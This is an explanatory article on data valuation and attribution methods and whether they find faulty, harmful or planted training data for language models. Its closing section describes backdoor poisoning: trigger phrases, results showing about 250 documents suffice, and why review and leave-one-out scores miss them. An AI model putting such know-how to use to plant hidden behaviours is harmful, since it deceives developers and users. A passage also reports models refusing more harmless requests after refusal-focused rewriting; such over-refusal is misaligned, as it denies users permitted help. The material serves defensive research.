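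The axioms leave some problems even when the values are used to set payments. Suppose A and B in the first example belong to different people, and A's owner submits a second copy of A. A, its copy and B are interchangeable, so each now gets 10 of the 30 points of credit. A's owner receives 20 points instead of 15, and B's owner receives only 10. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) notes that the values apply only to one fixed dataset. When a new patient joins the dataset, everyone's share can change.

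Shares also become very small in a large market. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the value of a dataset that differs usefully from the rest shrinks in proportion to (log I)/I, where I is the number of owners. This ratio falls from 0.23 for 10 owners to 0.007 for 1,000. An estimate accurate enough to divide money among ten hospitals could therefore be mostly noise for a thousand.

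A negative value is also easier to act on in a search for errors than in a payment scheme. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres and found that Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They suspect the cause was an unusual mix of patients, and they did not find wrong records there. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but Nottingham's patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly in age. The negative value was still a useful reason for a reviewer to look more closely, but a payment scheme that followed the values exactly would have charged the centre for contributing. Ghorbani and Zou say they do not propose paying people exactly by their values.

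## Can a point be valued without training the target model?

Computing full Shapley values takes too many training runs, and In-Run Data Shapley describes only one run. Several methods avoid training the target model, the one the developer wants to build. Some replace it with a model that takes much less compute, some compare the training data with a clean validation set, and others use a formula to estimate how hard each point will be to learn.

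### Nearest neighbours as a substitute

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier only stores its data, so it needs no training. Its Shapley values also follow from a short formula, which Jia, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, used as a substitute for the Shapley values of other models. Take one validation example and sort the n training points from nearest to farthest. Let mᵢ be 1 if point i has the same label as the validation example and 0 otherwise. If the score is the share of the k nearest points with the right label, the farthest point has the value mₙ/n, and each nearer point's value follows from the one behind it:

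φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/k × min(k, i)/i.

Suppose k is 1, the validation example is a cat, and the labels of five training points, from nearest to farthest, are cat, dog, cat, cat and dog. Their values are 0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The nearer "dog" gets a negative value, although its leave-one-out effect is 0 because removing it changes nothing while the nearest cat is present.

Most of the computation is sorting, so the time for each validation example grows only as n log n. Raw pixels don't measure similarity well, so Jia and colleagues ran the images through a network already trained on other pictures and compared its internal features. Using four other networks instead made little difference. On pictures of clothes with 10% of the labels flipped, this method found the flipped labels in fewer checks than Shapley values estimated by sampling and retraining the actual network. The substitute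 may have done better because its training involves no randomness.

This formula counts matching neighbours whether or not they change the result of the vote. Zhang and colleagues give a point credit only when it decides the vote, which is why their Banzhaf values missed many flipped labels but found ones that mattered. To value a point, their algorithm sorts the training points by distance and counts how many subsets of the nearer and farther points produce each possible vote. Combining the counts shows how often the point is decisive, without listing the subsets. For one test example and a ten-hour limit, the algorithm handled a million training points, while exact Shapley values under the same voting rule could not be finished for 10,000.

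Both kinds of value describe a nearest-neighbour classifier, but a deep network may depend on different points. Koh and Liang, for example, found that dog pictures helped their network recognise a fish.

### Trees that never saw the point

*Data-OOB* (Kwon and Zou, 2023) values points using decision trees, small models that classify an item through a series of simple tests. It trains 800 trees, each on n points drawn at random with replacement from a dataset of n points, so some points come up several times and others not at all. A tree's sample omits any given point with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, so about 294 of the trees are trained without it. The point's value is the share of those trees that predict its recorded label. If 30 of 294 trees predict the label "dog" for a point recorded as "dog", its value is 0.10.

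Like confident learning, Data-OOB needs no validation set. It took under 2.25 hours on one ordinary processor to value a million data points with 100 features each.

Kwon and Zou changed 10% of the labels in 12 datasets of tabular records. A standard clustering algorithm then split the values into a high group and a low group, and they counted the low group as flagged. They measured success with the F1 score,

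F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flags that are correct and recall is the share of wrong labels found. Flagging half of the points at random would score 0.17. The table shows five of the datasets, with 10,000 training points each.

| Dataset | Data-OOB | Nearest-neighbour Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| lawschool | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| pol | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| MiniBooNE | 0.63 | 0.41 |
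| covertype | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| jannis | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The wide range probably reflects how predictable the labels are. If the trees often get correct labels wrong, those labels receive low values too.

Duplicates are also a problem, because a tree that did not train on one copy of a record has a 63% chance of having trained on the other, and it can then repeat the wrong label. With five copies, the chance that it trained on at least one of the other four is 98%. Kwon and Zou suggest removing duplicates first.

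### Moving one dataset onto another

*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses optimal transport to measure how far the training data is from a clean validation set, without predicting labels. Each of the n training points is like a pile of sand weighing 1/n, and each of the m validation examples is like a hole with room for 1/m. The work of moving sand is its weight times the distance it moves. The optimal transport distance between the two datasets is the least total work needed to fill every hole, and it is low when the datasets are alike.

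The distance between a training point and a validation example has two parts:

C = distance between the inputs + c × distance between the labels,

where c is a constant. The distance between two labels is itself a transport cost, from all the training examples with the first label to all the validation examples with the second. "Cat" is therefore closer to "dog" than to "truck".

The software that finds the cheapest plan also produces a price fᵢ for each training point and gⱼ for each validation example. No pair of prices fᵢ + gⱼ exceeds the cost C between the two points, and the average of f plus the average of g equals the total transport cost. LAVA scores training point i as

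fᵢ − the average price of the other training points.

A positive score means that giving the point more weight would move the training data further from the validation set. The point's data value is the negative of this score.

For example, suppose the training data is the numbers 1, 2 and 9, and the validation set is 1, 2 and 3. The cheapest plan leaves the 1 and 2 in place and moves the 9 to 3, at a cost of 6 ÷ 3 = 2. More than one set of prices fits this plan:

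| Training point | First set of prices | Score | Second set of prices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4.5 | 5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| 9 | 9 | 7.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

Both sets single out the 9, but they disagree about whether 1 or 2 is the better point.

Just and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, a model's validation loss is at most the sum of its training loss, a multiple of the transport cost, and an error term. A low transport cost therefore limits how far validation loss can exceed training loss, but a high one does not show that the model will do badly.

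The next table gives results for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Just and colleagues used 10,000 clean validation images, except in the last row, where they used 2,000.

| Fault | Share of images affected | Share inspected | Share of faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong random noise added to the picture | 25% | under 30% | 100% |
| Square pattern added and label changed to "airplane" | 5% | 20% | at least 80% |
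| One cat picture blended into frog pictures | 0.1% | 22% | 80% |
| Labels changed at random | 25% | 50% | 80% |

Compared with checking at random, which would find half of the errors in half of the images, LAVA was much better at finding noisy pictures than wrong labels. Even so, it found more of the wrong labels than influence functions, TracIn or nearest-neighbour Shapley values did. Although LAVA avoided training the target model, Just and colleagues trained a separate network on the clean validation images and used its features to measure distances.

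### Reaching millions of points

LAVA compares every training point with every validation example, which takes a lot of memory. Kessler, Le and Nguyen (2024), in *SAVA*, calculate that a square table of distances needs 74 gigabytes for 100,000 points and 7,450 gigabytes for a million.

SAVA splits both datasets into batches and solves a small transport problem for each pair of a training batch and a validation batch. It then treats each batch as a point and finds the plan that moves the training batches onto the validation batches with the least total distance. A training point's score is a weighted sum of its scores in the small problems, with weights taken from that plan. With batches of 1,000, a million training points and 10,000 validation examples would require 10,000 small problems, each with a table of about 8 megabytes.

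The batch-level plan can't match individual points across the whole dataset, so its cost is at least the true transport cost and usually higher. Kessler and colleagues report that SAVA nonetheless performs about as well as LAVA and scales to datasets with millions of points. They also correct a LAVA theorem about how a common shortcut for calculating transport costs affects the scores.

### KAIROS

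In *KAIROS*, Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025) object that LAVA's prices are not unique, as in the example with the numbers, and that the shortcut shifts them further. They removed each point in turn, recalculated the transport cost, and compared the resulting ranking with LAVA's. The two rankings shared only 60 of their top 100 points. The same test on KAIROS, which uses a different distance, gave 99. They retrained no models, so the test shows that KAIROS calculates its own distance accurately, but not that it finds harmful points.

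KAIROS scores an input by

its average similarity to the validation examples − its average similarity to the other training points.

Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If it falls as e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them, the numbers 1, 2 and 9 score 0.28, 0.43 and 0.00. A single outlier scores about zero because it resembles no other point. A group of outliers that resemble one another scores below zero, and so does a group of good points that is more common in the training data than in the validation set.

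For labels, KAIROS trains a classifier on the validation set and measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the recorded label. This resembles the error-based methods, except that the classifier learns only from trusted examples. The final score combines the two parts.

Zhu and colleagues compared five methods on two image datasets and two text datasets. They corrupted 20% of the training data, usually 10,000 examples, and gave each method 300 clean validation examples. KAIROS found the corrupted points best in six of the eight tests and came second in the other two. LAVA was competitive when the inputs were noisy but not when the labels were wrong. On news articles with some words replaced by random ones, every method except KAIROS did little better than chance.

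KAIROS had a smaller advantage on planted data. When 3% of CIFAR-10 images carried an attack, it clearly beat LAVA at finding images with an added trigger pattern, but LAVA was slightly better at first when the attack blended one picture into others. When 10% of the text was planted, KAIROS was far better if the trigger was a writing style. The two were about equal at finding harmful examples mixed into data for fine-tuning a language model.

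### Is performance a poor detector?

Just and colleagues conclude from LAVA's results that changes in a model's performance are a poor way to find low-quality data. They argue that randomness in training can hide the effect of one point, and that a wrong label may barely change performance because models tolerate some errors.

The first reason has strong support, because Wang and Jia's leave-one-out rankings barely agreed from one random seed to the next. The second depends on what the developer is looking for. If a wrong label doesn't make the model worse, a method that measures harm should give it a score near zero.

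Measuring distance from clean data finds faulty or unusual points, which may not be harmful. In a test by Zhu and colleagues with 20% of the labels wrong, removing the points with the lowest values under KAIROS, Data-OOB or nearest-neighbour Shapley raised accuracy on a set of photographs, but removing those with the lowest values under LAVA did not. Distance can also miss harmful points that look normal. For example, the accurate Wikipedia answers that made Kaplan and colleagues' models forget older facts would closely resemble the accurate answers in a clean validation set.

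These methods also need a clean and representative validation set. If a hospital's validation set contains no records of children, correct records of children in its training data will look out of place. If reviewers mislabel memos as letters in both the validation set and the training data, the mislabeled training examples will look correct.

How much clean data a method needs varies widely. On film reviews with 20% of the data corrupted, Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the lowest-valued fifth was corrupted. LAVA needed 9,000 validation examples to reach 77%, while KAIROS needed 30. Just and colleagues point out that validation data can be cheap, at $12 per 1,000 labels from a crowdsourcing service. Labels that require several dermatologists to agree on each photograph of a rash would cost more.

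### Scoring difficulty before training

Ki, Choi and Chung (2023), in *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model*, need neither a validation set nor a trained model. They start from a theory of very wide networks with two layers, in which one number limits both how far the parameters move during training and how large the error on new data can be. That number is the data's complexity,

yᵀ H⁻¹ y,

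where y is the list of labels, written as +1 or −1, and H is a table of how similar each pair of inputs is. A point's complexity-gap score is the amount by which the complexity falls when the point is removed.

Suppose two similar inputs give an H with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. One point alone has a complexity of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Adding the second raises the complexity to 2.2 if the labels agree and to 20 if they differ, so the second point's score is 0.2 or 18. A label that contradicts similar examples therefore gets a very high score.

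Inverting H gives the scores for every point at once, but the computation grows as n³. The scores are partly correlated with measures that require training. On CIFAR-100, their rank correlation was 0.53 with a measure of how well models predict an example they have not trained on, and 0.29 with how often a model forgets an example during training.

A high score can mean that a point is mislabelled or just unusual. Ki and colleagues show that removing the lowest-scoring 40% of CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy by less than 1%, because those images are mostly typical and easy to learn. A developer who keeps the high-scoring images to train on less data will also keep many of the wrong labels. Deleting the high-scoring images would remove correct examples that the model cannot easily learn from the rest of the data.

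### No method wins every test

Jiang and colleagues' OpenDataVal benchmark compared eleven methods on 1,000 training points, with 5% to 20% of the labels flipped or the inputs made noisy. They also retrained a simple model after removing the highest-valued points and after adding points from the lowest-valued upwards. If a method values points well, accuracy should fall quickly in the first test and stay low for longer in the second. The table shows whether seven of the eleven methods did better than random values.

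| Method | Finding flipped labels | Finding noisy inputs | Removing the best points | Adding the worst points first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | no | no | yes | yes |
| Influence functions | no | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley | yes | yes | much better | much better |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | yes | yes | much better | much better |
| Banzhaf | no | no | yes | yes |
| LAVA | no | much better | yes | yes |
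| Data-OOB | much better | yes | no | much better |

On the MiniBooNE dataset with 20% of the labels flipped, Data-OOB had an F1 score of 0.65, nearest-neighbour Shapley 0.53 and random values 0.29.

LAVA's failure on flipped labels seems to conflict with its success on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its usual transport cost is more sensitive to the inputs than to the labels. The features probably matter too. Just and colleagues took their features from a network trained on clean labels for the same ten classes. Such a network tends to put pictures of the same class close together, so a wrong label stands out. Jiang and colleagues used general-purpose features for images and text, and the raw columns for tabular data.

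LAVA also did badly in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who flipped 5% of the labels in 12 datasets and had each method flag twice as many points as there were flipped labels. On average, nearest-neighbour Shapley caught 50% of the flipped labels, Banzhaf 23%, LAVA 16% and random values 8%, though the results varied a lot between runs.

### Random noise and real mistakes

In all of these detection tests, the researchers added the errors themselves. Random errors are easier to find than many real ones, partly because some real errors come from people confusing things that look alike.

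In one experiment, Just and colleagues found that LAVA was worse at detecting misplaced images when they resembled the class they were hidden in. They removed one class from the task and scattered its images among the other classes. Over the first 500 images inspected, LAVA's detection rate was 94% for deer hidden among trucks and 46% for cats hidden among dogs.

Random errors are also spread evenly, so most of a wrong label's neighbours still have correct labels. Suppose there are two classes and a method checks each label against those of its five nearest neighbours. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, at least three of the five will be wrong only 6% of the time. If similar items tend to share a mistake, so that 60% of the labels in one region are wrong, the figure for that region is 68%.

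Data-OOB should have the same weakness as confident learning here, because its trees learn the shared mistake from other points. Methods that use a validation set could do better, because a memo labelled "letter" would still differ from the letters in a correctly labelled validation set, however many other memos had the same wrong label. Somebody would first have to label that set independently, using a clear definition of a letter.

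## Do these methods work on language-model data?

Most language-model training text has no labels to flip, so researchers need another way to test these methods on it. They can train a model on documents that teach it something found nowhere else in its training data, then check whether a method finds those documents.

### Tracing invented facts

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, CATT. The researchers invented facts and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on documents stating them. Some facts state the constant value that a made-up function returns, and others are made-up sorting rules, such as which queue a stalled vehicle belongs in. The researchers then asked about each fact in wording that no training document used, and had each attribution method rank the documents by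 their influence on the answer.

If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in the top N. The main tests used 50 facts, so a random ranking would have about 2% recall. On the functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 90% with one document per fact to below 10% with 50 differently worded ones. EK-FAC's fell from 70% to 45%. No other gradient-based method, including TracIn, got above 35%. When the researchers added documents that copied the format of the questions but described irrelevant functions, TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method got above 32%.

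Plain word matching with BM25 did well throughout. BM25 is a search-engine formula that scores how many words a document shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The test suited it because each function has a unique name and each rule has distinctive vocabulary. Still, the gradient-based methods missed evidence that was in the text.

As with duplicates, a low score for one of 50 such documents could be correct, because removing only that document might have little effect. But all 50 should still rank above documents about other functions, which cannot have taught the model the answer.

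### How averaging hides the evidence

A language model's loss on a document is the average of its losses on the tokens, so the document's influence score is also the average of its tokens' scores. Only a few tokens may state the fact. Suppose one token in a 200-token document has a score of 10, and the other 199 have random scores around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the random scores has a standard deviation of about 14, which easily hides the 10. If a method averages only the ten highest token scores, an unrelated document gets about 2.1, give or take 0.2, and the document with the high-scoring token gets about 2.9.

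The usual loss makes the problem worse. If the model gives a token the probability p, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)].

Once the model has learned the fact, it may give the crucial token a probability p of 99%, which multiplies that token's gradient by 1 − p, or 0.01. For a filler word with a probability of 20%, the factor is 0.8. TRAK's formula contains the same factor.

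Yu and colleagues tried two fixes. They removed the factor by using the second loss, negative log-odds, and they counted only the highest-scoring tokens. The table shows recall when they simply multiplied gradients, with 50 documents per function and the misleading documents included.

| Loss | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1% | 30% |
| Negative log-odds | 35% | 100% |

Across six methods, the two repairs together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

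The repairs were also tested on an older fact-tracing benchmark by deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. A larger drop in accuracy means the method found documents the model had relied on. Changing the loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and using both repairs increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Most of the gain came from changing the loss, since counting only the top tokens changed the results by at most six points. The best number of tokens to count varies by task, and outside a benchmark developers have no known answers they can use to choose it.

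### Grammar and real facts

Real facts and rules of grammar are harder to isolate than invented ones. For each of four grammatical patterns, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one small language model on a full dataset and another on the same data without the sentences containing that pattern. They kept only the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern.

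With the largest dataset, the best influence method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", up to 51% for two other patterns, and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". Most of the remaining sentences were related. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "himself". BM25 found the reflexives every time but did worse than the best influence method on two of the other patterns.

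Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact named both halves of it, such as Paris and France. Another 66% named just one. The researchers scaled all gradients to the same size, which makes a single name count for more in a short text, so fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." scored highly.

These results may not be mistakes, because a sentence that mentions only Paris could help a model name France's capital by making "Paris" a more likely answer in general. The Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and the model trained without the relevant sentences was missing only 261 of those. So for most of the facts it knew, the Wikipedia model did not depend on the sentences the researchers expected to matter. They trained each model only once, so training randomness may have affected some of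 these figures.

For ordinary chatbot answers, nobody knows the correct ranking of the training documents. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared rankings from EK-FAC, which estimates influence, with rankings from BM25, which matches words, on 100 prompts. For a model with a billion parameters, the two methods shared 11% of their top 100 documents out of 100,000, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. EK-FAC took about an hour on 16 chips for each prompt. Anders and colleagues suggest finding candidates by word matching and using influence only to refine the list, but this would miss any influential document that shares few words with the answer.

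Influence scores can also change with wording that should not matter. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, slightly changed the wording or format of validation examples and used each version to choose 5% of a fine-tuning set. One of the methods they tested was LESS, which picks training examples whose gradients resemble those of the validation examples. For one model, the selections LESS made using two versions of the same maths word problems shared less than a quarter of their examples. Across five tests and two models, the overlap averaged about 60%.

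### Does acting on the scores help?

A developer who finds the responsible documents still has to decide what to do with them. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried deleting them. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to estimate which documents made it more likely to produce toxic passages. Deleting the top 10% of documents by this estimate and retraining cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half the documents cut it by 33%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by 21%.

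An ordinary toxicity classifier did better. Replacing the documents it flagged with clean text reduced toxicity by 39% on one measure and 46% on another, and slightly improved perplexity. The test favoured the classifier because the researchers also used it to measure the model's toxicity.

Coalson and colleagues then changed their method. They subtracted each token's influence on harmless text, since common words such as "the" had scored highly without being toxic. They looked for documents with many high-scoring tokens and selected those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the dataset. Instead of deleting the selected tokens, they penalised the model for predicting them. Training minimised

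−(sum of log p over the other tokens) + λ × (sum of log p over the selected tokens),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and they used 1. The table gives the results for a model with a billion parameters. The second column shows how many prompts led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts, and the last shows accuracy at predicting the final word of a passage.

| Treatment of the training data | Prompts that led to toxic text | Perplexity (lower is better) | Final-word accuracy |
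|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 18.7 | 51% |
| Remove documents with banned words | 45% | 18.5 | 50% |
| Remove documents flagged by a classifier | 36% | 18.6 | 49% |
| Penalise selected tokens | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46% |

Across four models, the penalty reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, depending on the model and the measure, but it also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Applying the penalty during later fine-tuning instead reduced toxicity nearly as much and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%.

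The last row of the table differs from the others in both how the researchers chose the text and what they did with it, so the penalty might work as well on tokens chosen by a simple classifier. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the study leaves open whether influence scores beat low-compute token classifiers once the compute needed to calculate the scores is included.

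Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one chip. Using the 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts reduced this to 7.5 hours, and the smaller model's selections worked about as well for training the larger ones. At that rate, scoring DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens would take 240,000 chip-hours, or ten days on 1,000 chips. It is unclear whether a model that small could find the causes of behaviour more complicated than toxic language.

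### Rewriting instead of deleting

Changing what an influential example teaches can have more effect than changing its weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to pick out the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that most encouraged this behaviour and the 2.5% that most discouraged it. In one example that discouraged it, a user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response compared them without expressing any doubt.

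They tried three changes on four models with between one and seven billion parameters. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Influence functions estimate exactly the effect of changing an example's weight, so this is a poor result for them. Rewriting the responses worked much better. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses gave an answer. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

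The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the largest of the four models. The table gives the model's scores on two safety tests after they changed either the examples that most encouraged refusal or random examples. With no examples changed, the model scored 79% on the first test and 84% on the second.

| Change | First test, chosen by influence | First test, random | Second test, chosen by influence | Second test, random |
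|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 78% | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Double the weight | 78% | 79% | 82% | 85% |
| Rewrite as refusals | 88% | 80% | 86% | 84% |
| Rewrite as compliance | 33% | 35% | 42% | 63% |

Rewriting examples had a clearly larger effect than deleting them, but choosing the examples by influence helped in only some cases. Rewriting them as refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and its score on a test of such requests fell from 52% to 25%.

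This is a reason to correct influential examples instead of deleting them, but to do that the developer has to know what a good response would be. Luo, Wang and colleagues say their approach suits behaviours with an obvious right response, such as declining to answer.

### Filters and trial runs

Developers of large language models usually decide which kinds of text to keep instead of scoring each document's influence. A common tool is a quality classifier, a small program that scores how closely a document resembles known good text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes how the DataComp-LM project trained one. The good examples were synthetic conversations with an AI assistant and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and the bad examples were random web pages. The trained classifier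 scores every document in the dataset, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones.

Such a classifier is fast enough for trillions of tokens, but it only measures how closely text resembles its examples, so a clear, well-written but false answer would probably score high. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) also warns that these filters' scores can reflect the sources of their examples rather than quality.

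To choose between classifiers, developers train small models on the data that each one favours. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developers used each classifier to sort the same English web text into quality tiers, repeated the better tiers more often, and trained a series of models of increasing size. Their own classifier was 1.35 times as efficient as DataComp-LM's, so models trained with it needed about 74% of the compute to reach the same performance on general web text. They ran these trials because, as DataComp-LM had also found, a classifier that agrees with human judgements does not necessarily produce a better model.

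Trial runs can detect the effect of a kind of text even though they cannot detect the effect of one document. By the earlier rule of 8(s/d)² runs, detecting the effect of a document that shifts the result by a thousandth of the standard deviation between runs takes 8 million runs with the document and 8 million without it. If the effects of 1,000 such documents add up, 8 runs with them and 8 without are enough to detect their combined effect.

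The same reasoning applies to choosing how much of each kind of text to include. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, calls these proportions critical to a model's performance. Developers can also remove a whole topic. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, researchers filtered out text about biological threats before training. Even after being fine-tuned on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, the filtered models did noticeably worse on a test of that knowledge than models trained on unfiltered data.

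Decisions about kinds of text can also be wrong. Matlin and colleagues point out that strict filtering can leave so little text that a long training run has to repeat it many times. In experiments with models of up to nine billion parameters, unfiltered text eventually gave better results than filtered text, so text that harms a model in a short run may help in a longer one.

### Is attribution worth its cost?

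Choosing data uses compute that a developer could have used for training. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, counted both uses in a study of more than 600 fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared word matching, similarity of meaning, perplexity and LESS's gradient scores. The methods that needed more compute for scoring often chose better data when that compute was left out of the comparison, but when it was included, perplexity and gradients were "almost never" the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

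The main reason is that computing an example's gradient takes about as much compute as training on it, so a developer who scores the whole dataset could have trained on all of it instead. The table shows the compute needed to choose 5% of a dataset and train on it once, where 1 is the compute needed to train on the full dataset once.

| Scoring method | Scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
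| Gradients from the same model | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Gradients from a model a tenth of the size | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Gradients from the same model, shared by 20 tasks | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Word matching | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Yin and Rush estimate that gradient scores become worthwhile when the model being trained is about ten times the size of the model used for scoring, and perplexity scores when it is about five times the size. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* that the gradient method in Yin and Rush's experiments matched the best alternatives once the compute for scoring was shared across 10 tasks, and beat them at 20.

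Luo, Zhang and colleagues add that a selection method has to produce a better model than random data does for the same total compute. Using less compute than a full training run is not enough, because training on a random 5% of the data uses even less. The method should also beat selection methods that need less compute. Removing near-duplicates can pass such a test. In one of their examples, it took about 890 chip-hours and saved about 4,300 chip-hours of training.

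The best evidence for attribution comes from MATES, which chooses data while a model trains. It takes a sample of documents, measures how the loss changes after one training step on each, and uses these measurements to train another model that predicts the influence of the rest. For a model with a billion parameters, choosing the data took 11.5% of the compute. Including that, MATES matched the performance of random selection with 43% as much compute. But the comparison was with random selection, which a good classifier of data quality also beats. *BLISS* (2025) reports a method that selects data using less compute than MATES.

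*DAiSy* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the benefits of choosing data during training largely disappear for language models once the compute used to score the data is counted. Its tests therefore compare methods after equal chip-hours as well as after equal amounts of text.

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should produce rules that developers can reuse. A ranking of documents applies to one run, but if it shows that a certain kind of text teaches a model to be rude, the developer can look for that kind of text in every later dataset without computing new scores. They would judge such rules on new data against classifiers and perplexity filters, giving each method the same total compute. The compute used to discover a rule would count toward its total, and the alternatives could use that amount for extra training. They say their position fails if attribution loses this comparison,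 but they report no experiments of their own.

The usefulness of attribution depends largely on whether the developer already knows what to look for. A developer who wants to remove toxic text can train a classifier to recognise it, so attribution would help only if it found text that the classifier misses. When a model misbehaves and nobody knows why, the developer has no examples to train a classifier on. The developer could then use attribution to score a sample of the data, read the documents with the highest scores, guess what they have in common, and test the guess by training a small model without that kind of text.

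## What if the bad points were planted on purpose?

An attacker can add examples, called poisoned points, to a training set to change how the finished model behaves. Much of a language model's training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, and outside contractors often supply the data for later training. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

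Poisoning makes both human review and prediction harder. Poisoned examples are rare and can look like ordinary text, so reviewers have to read a great deal to find one. They also act together. If 250 documents create a backdoor and 249 would have done the same, removing any one of them leaves the backdoor in place, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. The same is true of two copies of a bad record, because removing one leaves the other in the data.

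Even removing the whole group may barely change the validation score, because a model scores about the same with or without the backdoor on questions that don't contain the trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained poisoned and unpoisoned models with 4 billion parameters. On a set of standard tests, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

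### 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker can poison a model with far less text than researchers used to assume. The earlier assumption was that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

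Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with more text for larger models, as is normal. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest dataset.

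Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure during training, but producing it is a very simple behaviour. They did not test whether more complicated behaviours need more documents, or whether the backdoor survives the realistic later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have passed a developer's filters.

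Some smaller tests suggest that later training can weaken a backdoor. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the language-switching version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 corrective examples, the trigger worked less than 30% of the time. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, similar training brought the rate close to zero. But the corrective examples were German questions with English answers, chosen to counter this behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does could not choose examples so well.

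### What reviewers would have to read

If documents average 1,000 tokens, a dataset of 260 billion tokens has 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are about one in a million of them. By the 3/p rule, a random sample needs about 3.1 million documents for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. Reading that sample would take about 80 working years and cost $2.4 million at $15 an hour.

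Finding one poisoned document does not remove the backdoor. In these experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create one, so reviewers would need to remove about 150 of the 250 to be fairly sure of preventing it. If they read at random, they would have to read 60% of the dataset, which would take about 4,000 working years and cost $120 million. A reviewer who recognised one poisoned document could search the rest for the same phrase, which would be much faster but works only if the poisoned documents share recognisable text.

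An attacker can also plant more documents than necessary. If they planted 2,500, a filter would have to remove 96% of them to leave only 100.

### Does the number stay constant?

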